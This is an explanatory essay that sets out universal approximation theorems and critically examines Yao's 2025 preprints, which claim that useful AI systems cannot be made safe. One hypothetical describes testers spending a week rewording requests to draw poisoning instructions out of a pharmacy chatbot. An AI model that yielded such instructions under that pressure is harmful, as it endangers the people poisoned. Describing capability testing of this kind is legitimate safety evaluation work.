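# Whether capability and safety trade off for learned systems that are universal approximators

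## What is a universal approximator, and what counts as safe?

A family of functions is a universal approximator if, for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any margin of error, some member of the family stays within that margin of the function. Neural networks, the learned systems behind today's image recognisers and chatbots, form families of this kind. Mathematicians proved this for simple networks around 1989, as evidence that networks are flexible enough to be useful. Some writers on AI safety see a danger in the same flexibility. They argue that such a family can approximate harmful functions too, so perhaps any network able to do real work must also be able to do catastrophic things. On that view, people can make these systems safe only by giving up capability.

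Whether this follows depends on what the theorem covers and on what "safe" means.

### The universal approximation theorem

A neural network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the threshold), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the result. With one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between input and output, the network computes

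f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

where N is the number of units and the w's, b's and c's are the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the design before anyone sets the parameters. It defines a family of functions, one for each setting.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered weighted sums of units σ(w·x + b), where b is a threshold and σ is any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous target and every ε > 0, some such sum is within ε of the target at every point of the unit cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended this result to any closed and bounded set of inputs and allowed activation functions that jump. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer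 Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that when σ is piecewise continuous and locally bounded, these sums are universal approximators if and only if σ is not a polynomial. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every sum of units is also a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units one adds. The threshold also matters, because units that compute sin(w·x) without one can only produce odd functions and therefore cannot approximate the cosine, however many are used.

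The theorem therefore applies to a continuous target function on a bounded domain, with the allowed error fixed in advance, and it sets no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. The network is chosen after the target and the error, so universality is a property of the family of networks. A single trained network has fixed parameters and computes one function, although different prompts can make it perform many tasks.

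Cybenko's proof works by contradiction. If the sums could not approximate some continuous function, there would be a nonzero weighting of the points of the cube, with positive and negative weights allowed, under which every possible unit averages to zero. Cybenko shows that no such weighting exists. The proof does not produce a usable set of parameters.

Cybenko also looked at decisions, such as sorting inputs into allowed and forbidden. The correct output jumps at the boundary between the two, which a continuous network cannot reproduce exactly, so it misclassifies some inputs. He proved that a network can make the total volume of misclassified inputs as small as one likes, but warned that this "does not guarantee their location". For a single closed region, he showed that a network can confine the mistakes to a thin band just outside it.

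### A worked example

Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs) or close variants. A ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. This function is not a polynomial, so the theorem of Leshno and colleagues applies. A sum of ReLUs in one variable is a chain of straight pieces, and each unit adds one bend.

Suppose the target is x² on the interval from 0 to 1, with an allowed error of 0.01. Cut the interval into five pieces of length h = 0.2 and join the points of the curve at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with straight lines. The slopes are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, so five units are enough:

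g(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.2) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.4) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 0.8)

On the piece that starts at a, the network lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x). This error is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, or 0.01. At x = 0.5, for instance, the network returns 0.26 instead of 0.25. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same bound from the standard formula for interpolation error.

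A smaller error tolerance requires a bigger network. The output of a network with five ReLU units bends at most five times, so it has at most six straight pieces, and at least one has length 1/6 or more. The best straight line over a stretch of length h misses x² by up to h²/8, so no setting of the five units gets within 0.003 of x² everywhere. An architecture of fixed size is therefore not universal, and the family becomes universal only when it includes networks of every size.

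Deeper networks can need far fewer parameters to reach the same accuracy. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* describes a construction by the mathematician Dmitry Yarotsky in which the network repeatedly applies a tent-shaped function to its own output. Each repetition doubles the number of teeth, and subtracting scaled copies of these sawtooth waves from x gives the approximation to x² by straight pieces. After J repetitions there are 2^J pieces, but the number of parameters grows only in proportion to J. Ten repetitions give 1,024 pieces and an error below one in four million.

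### What the theorem leaves open

Approximation gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A grid with five steps per input has 5 cells for one input, nearly ten million for ten inputs, and about 10^70 for a hundred. Cybenko ended his paper by saying that he had dealt only with whether an approximation exists, and that he suspected most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) recounts a bound that Yarotsky proved in 2018 for very deep networks with W parameters and d inputs. If the target function's steepness stays below a fixed limit, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to W^(−2/d). Halving that error requires multiplying W by 2^(d/2), which is 2 for two inputs and roughly 10^15 for a hundred.

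Smoothness can greatly reduce the size of network needed. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) shows that a network of size about ε^(−d/s), up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for any target with s bounded derivatives, and proves a lower bound of about ε^(−d/(2s)). Some targets therefore need large networks however the ReLU units are arranged. These bounds describe the worst case over a whole class of functions, though. A particular useful function may need a far smaller network, as x² does, and so may a particular harmful one.

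Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning. Training starts from some setting of the parameters and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. This process may not reach a good setting even when one exists. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. The theorem does not rule out any of these.

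**Inputs outside the domain.** The five-unit network is accurate only between 0 and 1. At x = 10 it returns 17.2 instead of 100, and at x = −3 it returns 0 instead of 9. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2024) points out that the usual theorems allow errors that grow exponentially, or faster, with the size of the input. He also notes that networks cannot uniformly approximate even common functions such as sin(x) and e^x over the whole line unless the activation function is tailored to them. ReLU networks cannot do so because their output is a finite chain of straight pieces that ends in a straight line, while the sine keeps oscillating and the exponential outgrows every line. However, van Nuland proves that networks with one hidden layer can approximate functions everywhere if those functions approach zero far from the origin.

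**Transformers.** Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that processes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each represented as a list of numbers) and lets each position use information from the others. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) shows that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain if the network also receives trainable information about each token's position. Without that information, reordering the input only reorders the output, so the network cannot approximate most of these functions.

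Yun and colleagues measure error as an average over all inputs, whereas Cybenko bounded it at every input. A network can do very well on average and still be badly wrong on a small set of inputs, which may be the ones that matter for safety. Their construction also divides the input space into small cubes and needs a number of layers that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For ten tokens of two numbers each and cubes of side 0.1, it needs about 10^21 layers. Yun and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. They also distinguish universality from Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given unlimited memory, since neither property implies the other.

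### What a network could represent, what it can do, what it tends to do

A pharmacy chain might train a chatbot to answer customers' questions. One harmful behaviour would be explaining how to poison someone without detection.

Expressive capacity is the range of functions that the chatbot's architecture can represent with some setting of its parameters. If the architecture is large enough, the chatbot gives the poisoner's explanation on request under one setting, and answers every question with the shop's opening hours under another. Training does not change this range. We therefore cannot use expressive capacity to distinguish a dangerous chatbot from a harmless one with the same architecture.

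Capability is what people can get a particular trained system to do with realistic inputs and effort. To test for a capability, people might spend a week rewording requests, inventing cover stories and sampling thousands of answers. One usable answer shows that the system has the capability, but a week of failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because more skilled testers might have succeeded.

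Propensity is what the trained system tends to do in the situations it encounters. Suppose the testers got their explanation on the three-thousandth try, but a million ordinary conversations with customers contain no such explanation. The chatbot then has the capability but almost no propensity. Testing for capability requires a determined search for the behavior, while measuring propensity requires counting how often it occurs in typical use.

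If a system tends to do something, then it can do it, and if it can do it, then its architecture can represent it. The reverse doesn't hold for either step. The universal approximation theorem is only about what an architecture can represent, so an argument from it to a claim about a deployed chatbot needs other premises.

### Three meanings of "safe"

"Safe" is at least as ambiguous. In the technical literature, the word refers to three different properties, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

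Stability means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. It is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number that the ratio of output change to input change, |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|, never exceeds for any two different inputs. For x² between 0 and 1 the constant is 2, because x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y) and x + y never exceeds 2. The five-unit network has a constant of 1.8, the slope of its steepest piece, so a measurement error of 0.01 in the input shifts its output by at most 0.018. Stability can only be defined this way if we can measure the distance between inputs, which is easy for numbers and much more debatable for sentences.

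An output constraint requires every output to lie in a specified permitted set, which may vary with the input. A network can approximate a target closely and still violate a constraint that the target satisfies. Suppose the output must never exceed x². The target x² satisfies this constraint everywhere, but the five-unit network, which stays within 0.01 of the target, violates it at every input between 0 and 1 except the two ends and the points where two pieces meet. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that approximation theorems do not guarantee that a network satisfies constraints, though some networks, including the paper's own, are universal within a permitted set.

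Incapacity is the most demanding of the three. It means that no input can make the system produce the harmful result. Incapacity concerns results in the world, which depend on more than the function the network computes.

An imaginary drug pump shows how much these properties differ. Its controller reads a patient's blood pressure on a scale from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high) and sets the flow of a drug that lowers it. The rules permit a flow between 0 and 5 millilitres an hour, and the harm to avoid is the patient collapsing from low pressure.

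A controller that orders 50 millilitres an hour whatever the reading is a constant function. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so it is as stable as a function can be, yet it breaks the limit every time and makes patients collapse. Stability means that nearby inputs get similar outputs, whether those outputs are safe or harmful.

Now suppose the controller orders 5 millilitres an hour for readings up to 0.500 and nothing from 0.501 upwards, with a linear decrease in between. Every output is within the limit, but the Lipschitz constant is 5,000, and the controller gives the full flow to patients whose pressure is already low. A rule that tied the permitted flow to the reading would catch this. How well an output constraint protects people depends on how well its author chose the permitted set.

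A system can be safe through incapacity alone. Suppose the controller's orders swing between 0 and 50 millilitres an hour at readings 0.001 apart, but the pump's sealed reservoir holds only 2 millilitres, which is too little to harm anyone. The controller is unstable and breaks the limit, yet no reading can make it cause a collapse. The small reservoir provides all of the safety, but it also prevents the pump from treating anybody for long.

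In everyday speech, people also call a system safe when it seldom does harm, which is a claim about propensity. The pharmacy chatbot is safe in this sense, even though the testers have shown that it fails the test of incapacity.

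## What is the argument that a useful universal approximator must be unsafe?

In the preprint *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) claims to prove that any universal approximator able to do real-world tasks must fail catastrophically, and that no training or safety method can prevent this. Yao compares the result to the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. If the proof is correct, people who build neural networks have to choose between usefulness and safety.

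Yao posted this 17-page preprint to arXiv in July 2025, before any journal or conference had reviewed it. Its arXiv record lists a single version and no later publication. Searches for the title on arXiv and the web turned up copies and machine-written summaries, but no replies or citations. The objections below therefore come from comparing the preprint's own definitions, steps and figures, not from published critics.

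### The four steps

The main theorem has a four-step proof. In plainer words than the original, the steps are:

1. Almost every smooth function is catastrophic. It is dense with singularities, points near which its behaviour changes rapidly.
2. Real-world tasks are catastrophic too. Adversarial examples exist for every kind of model, which shows that the functions these tasks require are themselves abrupt. A useful model has to learn them.
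3. A universal approximator can approximate any continuous function, so it can approximate catastrophic ones.
4. Therefore no system is both useful and safe. Any useful universal approximator has dense catastrophic failures.

Yao calls this behaviour "(ε, δ)-catastrophic" but never formally defines the term. It appears to mean that a change in the input smaller than δ can move the output by more than ε. For example, the drug pump's controller cuts the flow from 5 millilitres an hour to nothing between readings of 0.500 and 0.501. With δ = 0.002 and ε = 1, a reading of 0.500 is catastrophic, because a shift of 0.001 changes the flow by 5. A system is safe in this sense if it has no catastrophic inputs, so safety here is a form of stability.

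Step 1 relies on a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney that classifies the singularities smooth maps typically have. Yao takes the theorem to mean that a smooth function picked at random is certain to be dense with catastrophes. Larger networks can approximate smooth functions more closely, so Yao infers that a large enough network, also picked at random, will almost surely be catastrophic almost everywhere. The theorem may not support Yao's reading, and engineers train networks instead of picking them at random.

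The main evidence for step 2 is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model err. Yao points out that attackers can find them for virtually any input and in every architecture, and concludes that the abruptness comes from the task. But by the usual definition, the alteration does not change the correct answer, so the abruptness might come only from the model.

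The preprint's second line of evidence is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. In trained networks, the response in the most sensitive direction is typically a million to a hundred million times the response in the least sensitive one. Yao argues that complex tasks make this imbalance unavoidable and that it guarantees catastrophes. But the matrix does not measure how the output responds to changes in the input, such as adversarial examples.

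The argument depends mostly on step 2. Suppose a task requires an output that jumps by 5 between two inputs 0.001 apart, and a network stays within 0.1 of the required output at both. The network's outputs must then differ by at least 4.8, so it is unstable there, whether or not most functions are unstable. Without step 2, the other premises show only that most functions are unstable and that a family of networks includes some of them, not that the network somebody trains and uses is unstable.

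### Two terms that change their meaning

The preprint first uses "catastrophic" to describe a function's shape. For ReLU networks, it counts every boundary where a unit switches on as catastrophic. The five-unit network that approximates x² has one at 0.2, where its slope rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The function bends there but doesn't change abruptly. Moving the input 0.01 to the left of that point changes the output by 0.002, and moving it 0.01 to the right changes the output by 0.006.

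Having a bend, changing abruptly and causing harm are three different properties. An image recogniser that switches from "tabby" to "Persian" when one pixel changes is abrupt but harmless. The pump controller that always orders 50 millilitres an hour causes harm even though its output never changes. Yao moves from one property to another without justifying each step. In one of the preprint's corollaries, for instance, Yao concludes that an AI system capable of solving alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) would have dense catastrophes and is "therefore unaligned". Even if the system's outputs did change abruptly at many inputs, that would not show that it acts against anyone's intentions.

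The phrase "can approximate" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3, as in the approximation theorem, it describes a family of networks, while in step 4 it describes a single system. Yao writes that a useful system "must have the capability to approximate catastrophic functions", and two sentences later that it "must exhibit dense catastrophic failures". The proof moves from what an architecture can represent, to what one system can do, to what that system does. The same family also contains constant functions, so the same reasoning would show that every chatbot is perfectly stable.

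### The Impossibility Sandwich

Yao also states the argument in terms of a network's complexity, C, counted in neurons or parameters. C₀ is the most complexity a network can have and still be safe, and C_min is the least it needs to be useful. The "Impossibility Sandwich" is the claim that C_min is far greater than C₀. If so, no network can be both useful and safe, because its complexity would have to be at least C_min and at most C₀.

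C_min comes from information theory. In a task such as modelling English, the input carries much information about the right output, and a network needs enough parameters to hold what it must learn. The preprint gives no figure for C_min, stating only that it is large for any non-trivial task.

C₀ comes from the geometry of ReLU networks. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a straight line across the input space, and more units draw more lines. Yao treats inputs close to these lines as catastrophic. For 100 units, a domain of radius 1 and changes of size 0.01, the estimate is that about 43% of the input space is catastrophic. The preprint then derives a limit for networks with d inputs:

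C₀ ≈ ρ·δ^(d−1)/α, with α = ln 2/d!

Here ρ is the share of the input space that one accepts as catastrophic, and δ is the size of the change. With two inputs, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the safe limit is about 0.00003. The preprint puts GPT-4 at about 10^12 parameters and the image recogniser ResNet-152 at about 10^8, and concludes that they exceed the limit by factors of 10^17 and 10^13.

Taken at face value, a limit of 0.00003 parameters rules out every network, because a network has at least one. The argument then reduces to the claim that no neural network is safe, however much complexity a useful task requires. The figure also comes from an example with two inputs. GPT-4 and ResNet-152 take thousands, and the formula depends heavily on the number of inputs.

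### The trilemma and the corollaries

From these bounds Yao draws a trilemma for anyone who develops such systems:

- **Accept dense failures.** Developers build capable systems, monitor them, and settle for statistical safety.
- **Limit capability.** Developers keep complexity below C₀, which in the preprint's view means giving up useful systems.
- **Reframe safety.** Developers stop aiming for (ε, δ)-safety and look for ways to operate safely with systems that nobody fully controls.

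Yao insists that there is no fourth option. However, the trilemma constrains only people who want stability at nearly every possible input. Someone who uses "safe" to mean an output constraint or incapacity has already abandoned (ε, δ)-safety, so they lose nothing by reframing safety.

The preprint derives further impossibilities from its main theorem. One is that no universal approximator can mathematically guarantee another's safety. The reasoning is that a verifier must handle arbitrarily complex functions, so it must itself be a universal approximator. It would then have dense catastrophes too, which would make its guarantees unreliable.

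But a verifier can reason about a complicated function without approximating it. For example, anyone can find the five-unit network's Lipschitz constant by adding 0.2 and four times 0.4. Proof assistants, programs that check each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules, can verify statements about infinite sets of functions without being neural networks. Checking a large network may take far too long, but that doesn't make the verifier unreliable.

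Another corollary concerns systems that modify themselves to become safer. Yao argues that self-modification adds at least as many catastrophes as the system already had, so the total density at least doubles. But density here is a share of the input space, so it cannot exceed 1. Yao has already put it at almost exactly 1 for large networks, which are the cases that matter, so it cannot double there.

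Yao uses such corollaries to rule out whole research programmes, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback derived from written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the truth. Yao also calls interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally, self-defeating. These conclusions all assume the main theorem, so they don't support it.

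### Why networks work in practice

Yao argues that a neural network can be useful while remaining fundamentally uncontrollable, because most of its failures are latent. This is a reply to the objection that neural networks would not be so useful if they were so unstable.

Part of the explanation is that real data fill very little of the input space. Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static rather than a photograph. Tests on ordinary photographs will therefore seldom reveal a catastrophe, though an attacker can search for one. Yao adds that many tasks tolerate some errors, and that training favours parameter settings that are stable around the training data. Neither fact guarantees anything about how the system behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

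Some of this is plausible, because propensity and capability can differ in this way. But the thinness of the data cannot by itself explain the good behaviour. If catastrophes fill nearly all of the input space, a thin slice through it should be full of them too. Training must therefore account for most of the good behaviour. If training does select settings that are stable near the data, trained networks differ from randomly chosen ones, and the random choice in step 1 is a poor guide to them.

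The answer also weakens step 2, which depends on useful models being unstable because their tasks are unstable. If the failures lie outside the data people use to judge usefulness, a model without those failures would do just as well on that data. Yao could reply that no training method can remove the failures, but that would be a claim about the limits of training, which the approximation theorem does not address.

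### The companion preprint

A month earlier, *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) had made a broader case against safe machine learning. It begins with an argument it calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning where they cannot write down all the rules. To teach a network a safety rule, they need examples that mark out its boundaries in every context, and producing those examples would require the complete rule they could not write.

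Nobody can write down the complete rule for recognising a cat either, yet networks learn to recognise cats from incomplete examples. They make mistakes, and the paradox is a fair reason to expect mistakes in learned safety rules too. Yao argues that even rare mistakes will become unacceptable because more capable systems can do more damage, so the error rate society tolerates must shrink towards zero. Even at one failure per billion decisions, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days.

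*The Alignment Trap* then adds three claims that do not appear in the four-step argument:

- **Safe policies are vanishingly rare.** A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input. Yao argues that the parameter settings that give a ReLU network a robustly safe policy have measure zero, as a line has no area, so a random setting has no chance of being safe. (In the paper's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies passed the safety threshold.)
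- **Checking safety is intractable.** The proof constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when a given logical formula is true for it. Certifying the policy then means certifying that the formula is true for every input, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.
- **Training for capability works against safety.** Yao claims that in highly capable systems, the changes to the parameters that increase capability generally reduce safety.

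The paper supports its claim about training with a two-sentence sketch. According to the sketch, capability comes from smoothing the data into broad patterns, which wears away the sharp, arbitrary exceptions that safety depends on. The appendix gives fuller proofs of several other theorems but not of this one, and the paper reports no measurements of the two directions in any network.

The July preprint reverses these roles, with capability requiring sharp boundaries and safety defined as smoothness. The two papers conflict because they define safety differently, so their arguments don't combine into one stronger case. *The Alignment Trap* counts an output as safe when its harm is zero, which is an output constraint. A rule such as "never name this poison" may well need a sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden answers, so a system that followed it exactly could fail the July preprint's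 standard.

*The Alignment Trap* also ends with a trilemma, but a milder one in one respect. It treats limiting capability as a real option, in which developers keep to systems simple enough for formal guarantees. That describes a trade-off in which some less capable systems are both useful and verifiable, whereas the July preprint leaves no such systems.

Yao is also the sole author of this paper, and no journal or conference version was found. Yao writes in the acknowledgements that exchanges with large language models helped develop the proofs, and describes a formal check of the core theorems in Lean, a proof assistant, as still in progress.

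Unlike the July preprint, *The Alignment Trap* has been cited by other papers. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, reports its theorems as proved and blames the practice of fixing a specification of values in advance, not the goal of alignment itself. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Yao for the claim that verification is intractable, but adds that such worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Neither paper independently checks the proofs.

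### Older impossibility claims

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts dozens of such results by whether the obstacle lies in deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs or intractability. Several of the results about safety rest on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. But many programs can easily be shown to be safe, such as one that prints the time and stops.

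Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that probabilistic guarantees of safety are attainable but perfect ones are not, and they warned that some of the theorems they had collected were too specific or relied on hidden assumptions. Peer-reviewed work also tends to make narrower claims than Yao's. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, published in the AAAI proceedings, proves that when the number of agents or objectives is large enough, bringing the agents into approximate agreement involves an overhead that no amount of computing power can remove. Yao makes a much stronger claim in step 4, that every useful universal approximator is unsafe, including any that somebody could check.

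## Are almost all functions unstable?

Step 1 of Yao's proof uses Whitney's 1955 theorem to argue that almost all smooth functions are dense with abrupt changes. But the theorem describes where a smooth map flattens its domain, and in the flattened direction the output responds less to the input, not more. As before, the objections to Yao's proofs come from checking them against the mathematics, not from published critics.

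### What Whitney proved

A smooth map from the plane to the plane takes each point (x, y) to a point (u, v). Near most points it stretches, shrinks and turns small shapes without collapsing them. The Jacobian,

J = (∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂y) − (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂x),

gives the factor by which the map multiplies very small areas (a negative sign means that it also flips them over). A point is singular if J is zero there, which means that the map squashes the area around it flat in at least one direction.

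Whitney found two kinds of singular points that remain when a smooth map of the plane changes slightly. At a fold, the map doubles the plane over like a sheet of paper, and in suitable coordinates it takes (x, y) to (x², y). At a cusp, two folds meet. Ruas (2022), in *Old and new results on density of stable mappings*, reviews the proof that every smooth map of the plane has maps arbitrarily near it whose only singular points are folds, which lie along smooth curves, and isolated cusps. According to *Around the topological classification problem of polynomial maps* (2025), small changes should make any more complicated singularity disappear or split into simpler ones.

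Having only folds and cusps is therefore a generic property of these maps. A set of functions is open if all functions close enough to any member also belong to the set, and dense if every function has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. A property is generic if it holds on an open and dense set, or at least on the intersection of a sequence of such sets.

The map from (x, y) to (x, y³ + xy) has Jacobian determinant x + 3y², so its singular points form the parabola x = −3y², with a cusp at the origin and folds at every other point on the parabola. A parabola has no area, so a point picked at random from a square has probability zero of lying on it.

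The output doesn't jump at the parabola either. At the singular point (−3, 1), the second output is −2, and raising y by 0.01 changes it by 0.0003. At (−3, 2), a nonsingular point, the same step changes it by 0.09, about 300 times as much. Over the square from −3 to 3 in each direction, the output never moves more than 31 times as far as the input.

Singular points can be dense only in the degenerate case where J is zero everywhere, because J is continuous and would be zero arbitrarily near every point. For example, every point in the domain of a constant map is singular, yet the map is as stable as a map can be.

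The word "catastrophe" entered this subject through René Thom, who developed catastrophe theory in the 1960s to describe systems that settle into an equilibrium. Suppose a system settles at a value of y that solves y³ + xy = v, with x fixed at −3, while v slowly increases. Between v = −2 and v = 2 there are three solutions. A system at the lowest one stays there until v reaches 2, where that solution vanishes at y = −1 and the system has to jump to y = 2. The jump comes from running the map backwards, from output to input, whereas an ordinary network runs forwards.

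Neural networks usually have far more than two inputs, and Whitney's result only partly carries over to higher dimensions. He conjectured that the maps whose shape survives small alterations are dense in every dimension. Thom refuted this, and John Mather worked out exactly where it holds (Goresky 2012, *Introduction to the Papers of R. Thom and J. Mather*). For maps between spaces of equal dimension, it holds only below nine dimensions. But the singular points of a generic map are rare in every dimension. Thom's transversality theorem, which describes how such a map meets the set of possible singularities, implies that its singular points have lower dimension than the domain and therefore no volume.

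### Smooth functions with a single output

Many networks return a single number, such as a score. When such a function is smooth, its singular points are called critical points. These are the points where every slope is zero, like the peaks, pits and passes of a landscape. Ruas quotes Whitney's summary of an earlier result by Marston Morse, that any such function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one whose critical points are isolated and non-degenerate. A critical point is non-degenerate if the matrix of second derivatives has a non-zero determinant there, which rules out points like the one x³ has at 0. Functions whose critical points are all non-degenerate are now called Morse functions, and being one is a generic property. A small step of length δ from a peak of a Morse function changes the output only by an amount proportional to δ².

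A more basic fact also counts against step 1. A continuously differentiable function on a closed, bounded, convex domain has a maximum steepness, L, because its steepness is continuous. The straight line between any two inputs stays inside the domain, so the output can change by at most L times the distance between them. Every such function therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, and changing the input by less than ε/L cannot change the output by more than ε.

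A Lipschitz bound may be no use in practice, because the constant L can be enormous. The function sin(1,000,000x) is smooth, but it can swing from −1 to 1 when x moves by about 0.000003. Its Lipschitz constant of a million puts no useful limit on how much the output can change when x changes by 0.001.

So smoothness neither guarantees useful stability nor makes instability typical. Suppose we measure the distance between two functions by the largest gap between their values or between their slopes, whichever is greater. Then the functions whose steepest slope is below 2 form an open set, and so do those whose steepest slope is above 2. Each set contains a whole neighbourhood of functions outside the other, so neither kind is generic.

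### The nearest true theorem

If we instead compare functions only by their values and ignore their slopes, every function has very steep functions near it. We can add a ripple 0.001 high to any function and make the ripple as steep as we like, and the new function will never differ from the old one by more than 0.001.

Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz each proved a version of this in 1931. Among continuous functions on an interval, with distance measured by the largest gap in values, the generic function has no derivative at any point, and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant on any part of the interval. This is the established theorem closest to what Yao needs.

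These functions are still continuous, so on a closed, bounded interval, for each ε there is a δ such that changing the input by less than δ changes the output by at most ε. But these functions have no fixed limit on the ratio of output change to input change.

A family of functions can be dense even if none of its members has the generic property. The generic continuous function on an interval is nowhere differentiable, but polynomials can approximate every continuous function there and are all differentiable. Similarly, there are fractions arbitrarily close to every real number, although the generic real number is irrational. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so it has a steepest piece and therefore a finite Lipschitz constant. These networks form a dense family that contains no nowhere differentiable function.

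A network can still approximate a wild function closely enough to be unstable at the scales that matter. Whether anyone would want this depends on the task, which Yao's second step addresses.

### Why "measure 1" needs a measure

Yao claims that the functions with dense catastrophes have "measure 1", which is stronger than claiming that having them is a generic property. A measure assigns sizes to sets, as length does for sets of numbers, and measure 1 here means probability 1. A generic property need not have probability 1. For example, suppose we number the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the n-th with an open interval of length 0.01/2^n. Together these intervals form an open and dense set with a total length of at most 0.01. A random number between 0 and 1 therefore has at most a 1% chance of falling in this set, even though membership is a generic property.

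Length is the obvious measure for numbers, but spaces of functions are infinite-dimensional and have no equivalent of length or volume. Anyone who says "almost every function" in the sense of probability therefore has to say how to draw the function. A polynomial of degree five with random coefficients is smooth with probability 1, while a random path of Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a jittering particle, is nowhere differentiable with probability 1.

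Yao's proof starts from an unspecified measure on a network's parameters, which gives a measure on the functions the network can compute. Yao then asserts that, as networks grow, the measures on functions converge to a limit under which almost every function is catastrophic, but doesn't specify this limit or prove that it exists.

Even a genuine limit would not be enough, because a property can have probability 1 in the limit and probability 0 at every stage before it. For example, as n grows, the distribution of a number drawn at random from 1/n, 2/n, …, n/n approaches the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A number drawn from that uniform distribution is irrational with probability 1, but every number drawn from the list is rational, whatever n is.

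Yao also says that the space of smooth functions is "equipped with an appropriate topology" (a rule for which functions count as near one another), but doesn't name one. Ruas uses the cusp map from above to show that the choice can matter. Adding x²y/n to the map's second output gives a new map that approaches the original on any bounded region as n grows, but has a second cusp at (−n, 0), which moves further away. Whether the original map keeps its shape under small alterations therefore depends on whether nearness must hold over the whole plane or only on bounded regions. The classical universal approximation theorems control only the values on a bounded domain, so they don't show that networks are dense under the stricter topology that Whitney used, which also controls derivatives.

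### Are safe policies vanishingly rare?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao claims that policies safe with a margin have measure zero in the space of a network's parameters. This space is finite-dimensional, so the claim has a clear meaning.

Suppose the drug pump's controller orders a + b·r millilitres an hour at a pressure reading of r, where r runs from 0 to 1. The controller stays within the permitted 0 to 5 millilitres an hour at every reading if both a and a + b lie between 0 and 5. The pairs (a, b) that meet this condition form a parallelogram of area 25 in the plane. If we demand a margin, so that every order lies between 1 and 4, the area is still 9.

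In the appendix, Yao defines a safety margin for each parameter setting and states that it varies continuously with the parameters. So if a setting has a margin of 0.3 and safety requires 0.1, all sufficiently close settings also have a margin above 0.1. The settings that exceed the required margin therefore form an open set, which has positive volume unless it is empty.

Yao reaches the opposite conclusion by moving the parameters in the direction that shrinks the margin until it falls below the limit. But if the margin starts above the limit, this takes a step of at least some minimum length, and the proof requires unsafe settings at arbitrarily small distances. Even if there were unsafe settings arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe settings could still fill nearly all of the space, just as removing the fractions from the number line leaves nearly all of it.

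Safe settings have measure zero when safety requires exact equality. If the pump must deliver exactly 3 millilitres at every reading, the only safe setting is a = 3 and b = 0, a single point with zero area. Allowing any error, however small, gives the safe settings a positive area.

Yao tries to rule this out with a theorem meant to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to every tolerance above zero. The proof assumes that every policy that meets a looser limit on failures also meets a stricter one. The reverse is true, because a policy that fails on one input in a thousand also meets a limit of one in a hundred.

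Another theorem in the paper states that training paths almost never reach the safe set. The theorem assumes that this set is thin, with a dimension more than one below that of the parameter space, so it is not evidence that safe policies are rare. It also treats the path as a generic curve, although training steers towards a target. For example, a training procedure that repeatedly reduces (a − 3)² + b² gets arbitrarily close to the single correct setting of the pump, even though that setting has measure zero.

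The paper's own simulation also fits badly with the claim that safe policies have measure zero. In it, 0.372% of random linear policies passed the safety threshold, so random search would find one in about 270 draws. Yao argues from the PAC-Bayes inequality, a bound from learning theory, that no finite dataset can move a learner onto a set that had probability zero beforehand. But at a probability of 0.372%, singling out the passing policies takes about 8 bits of information.

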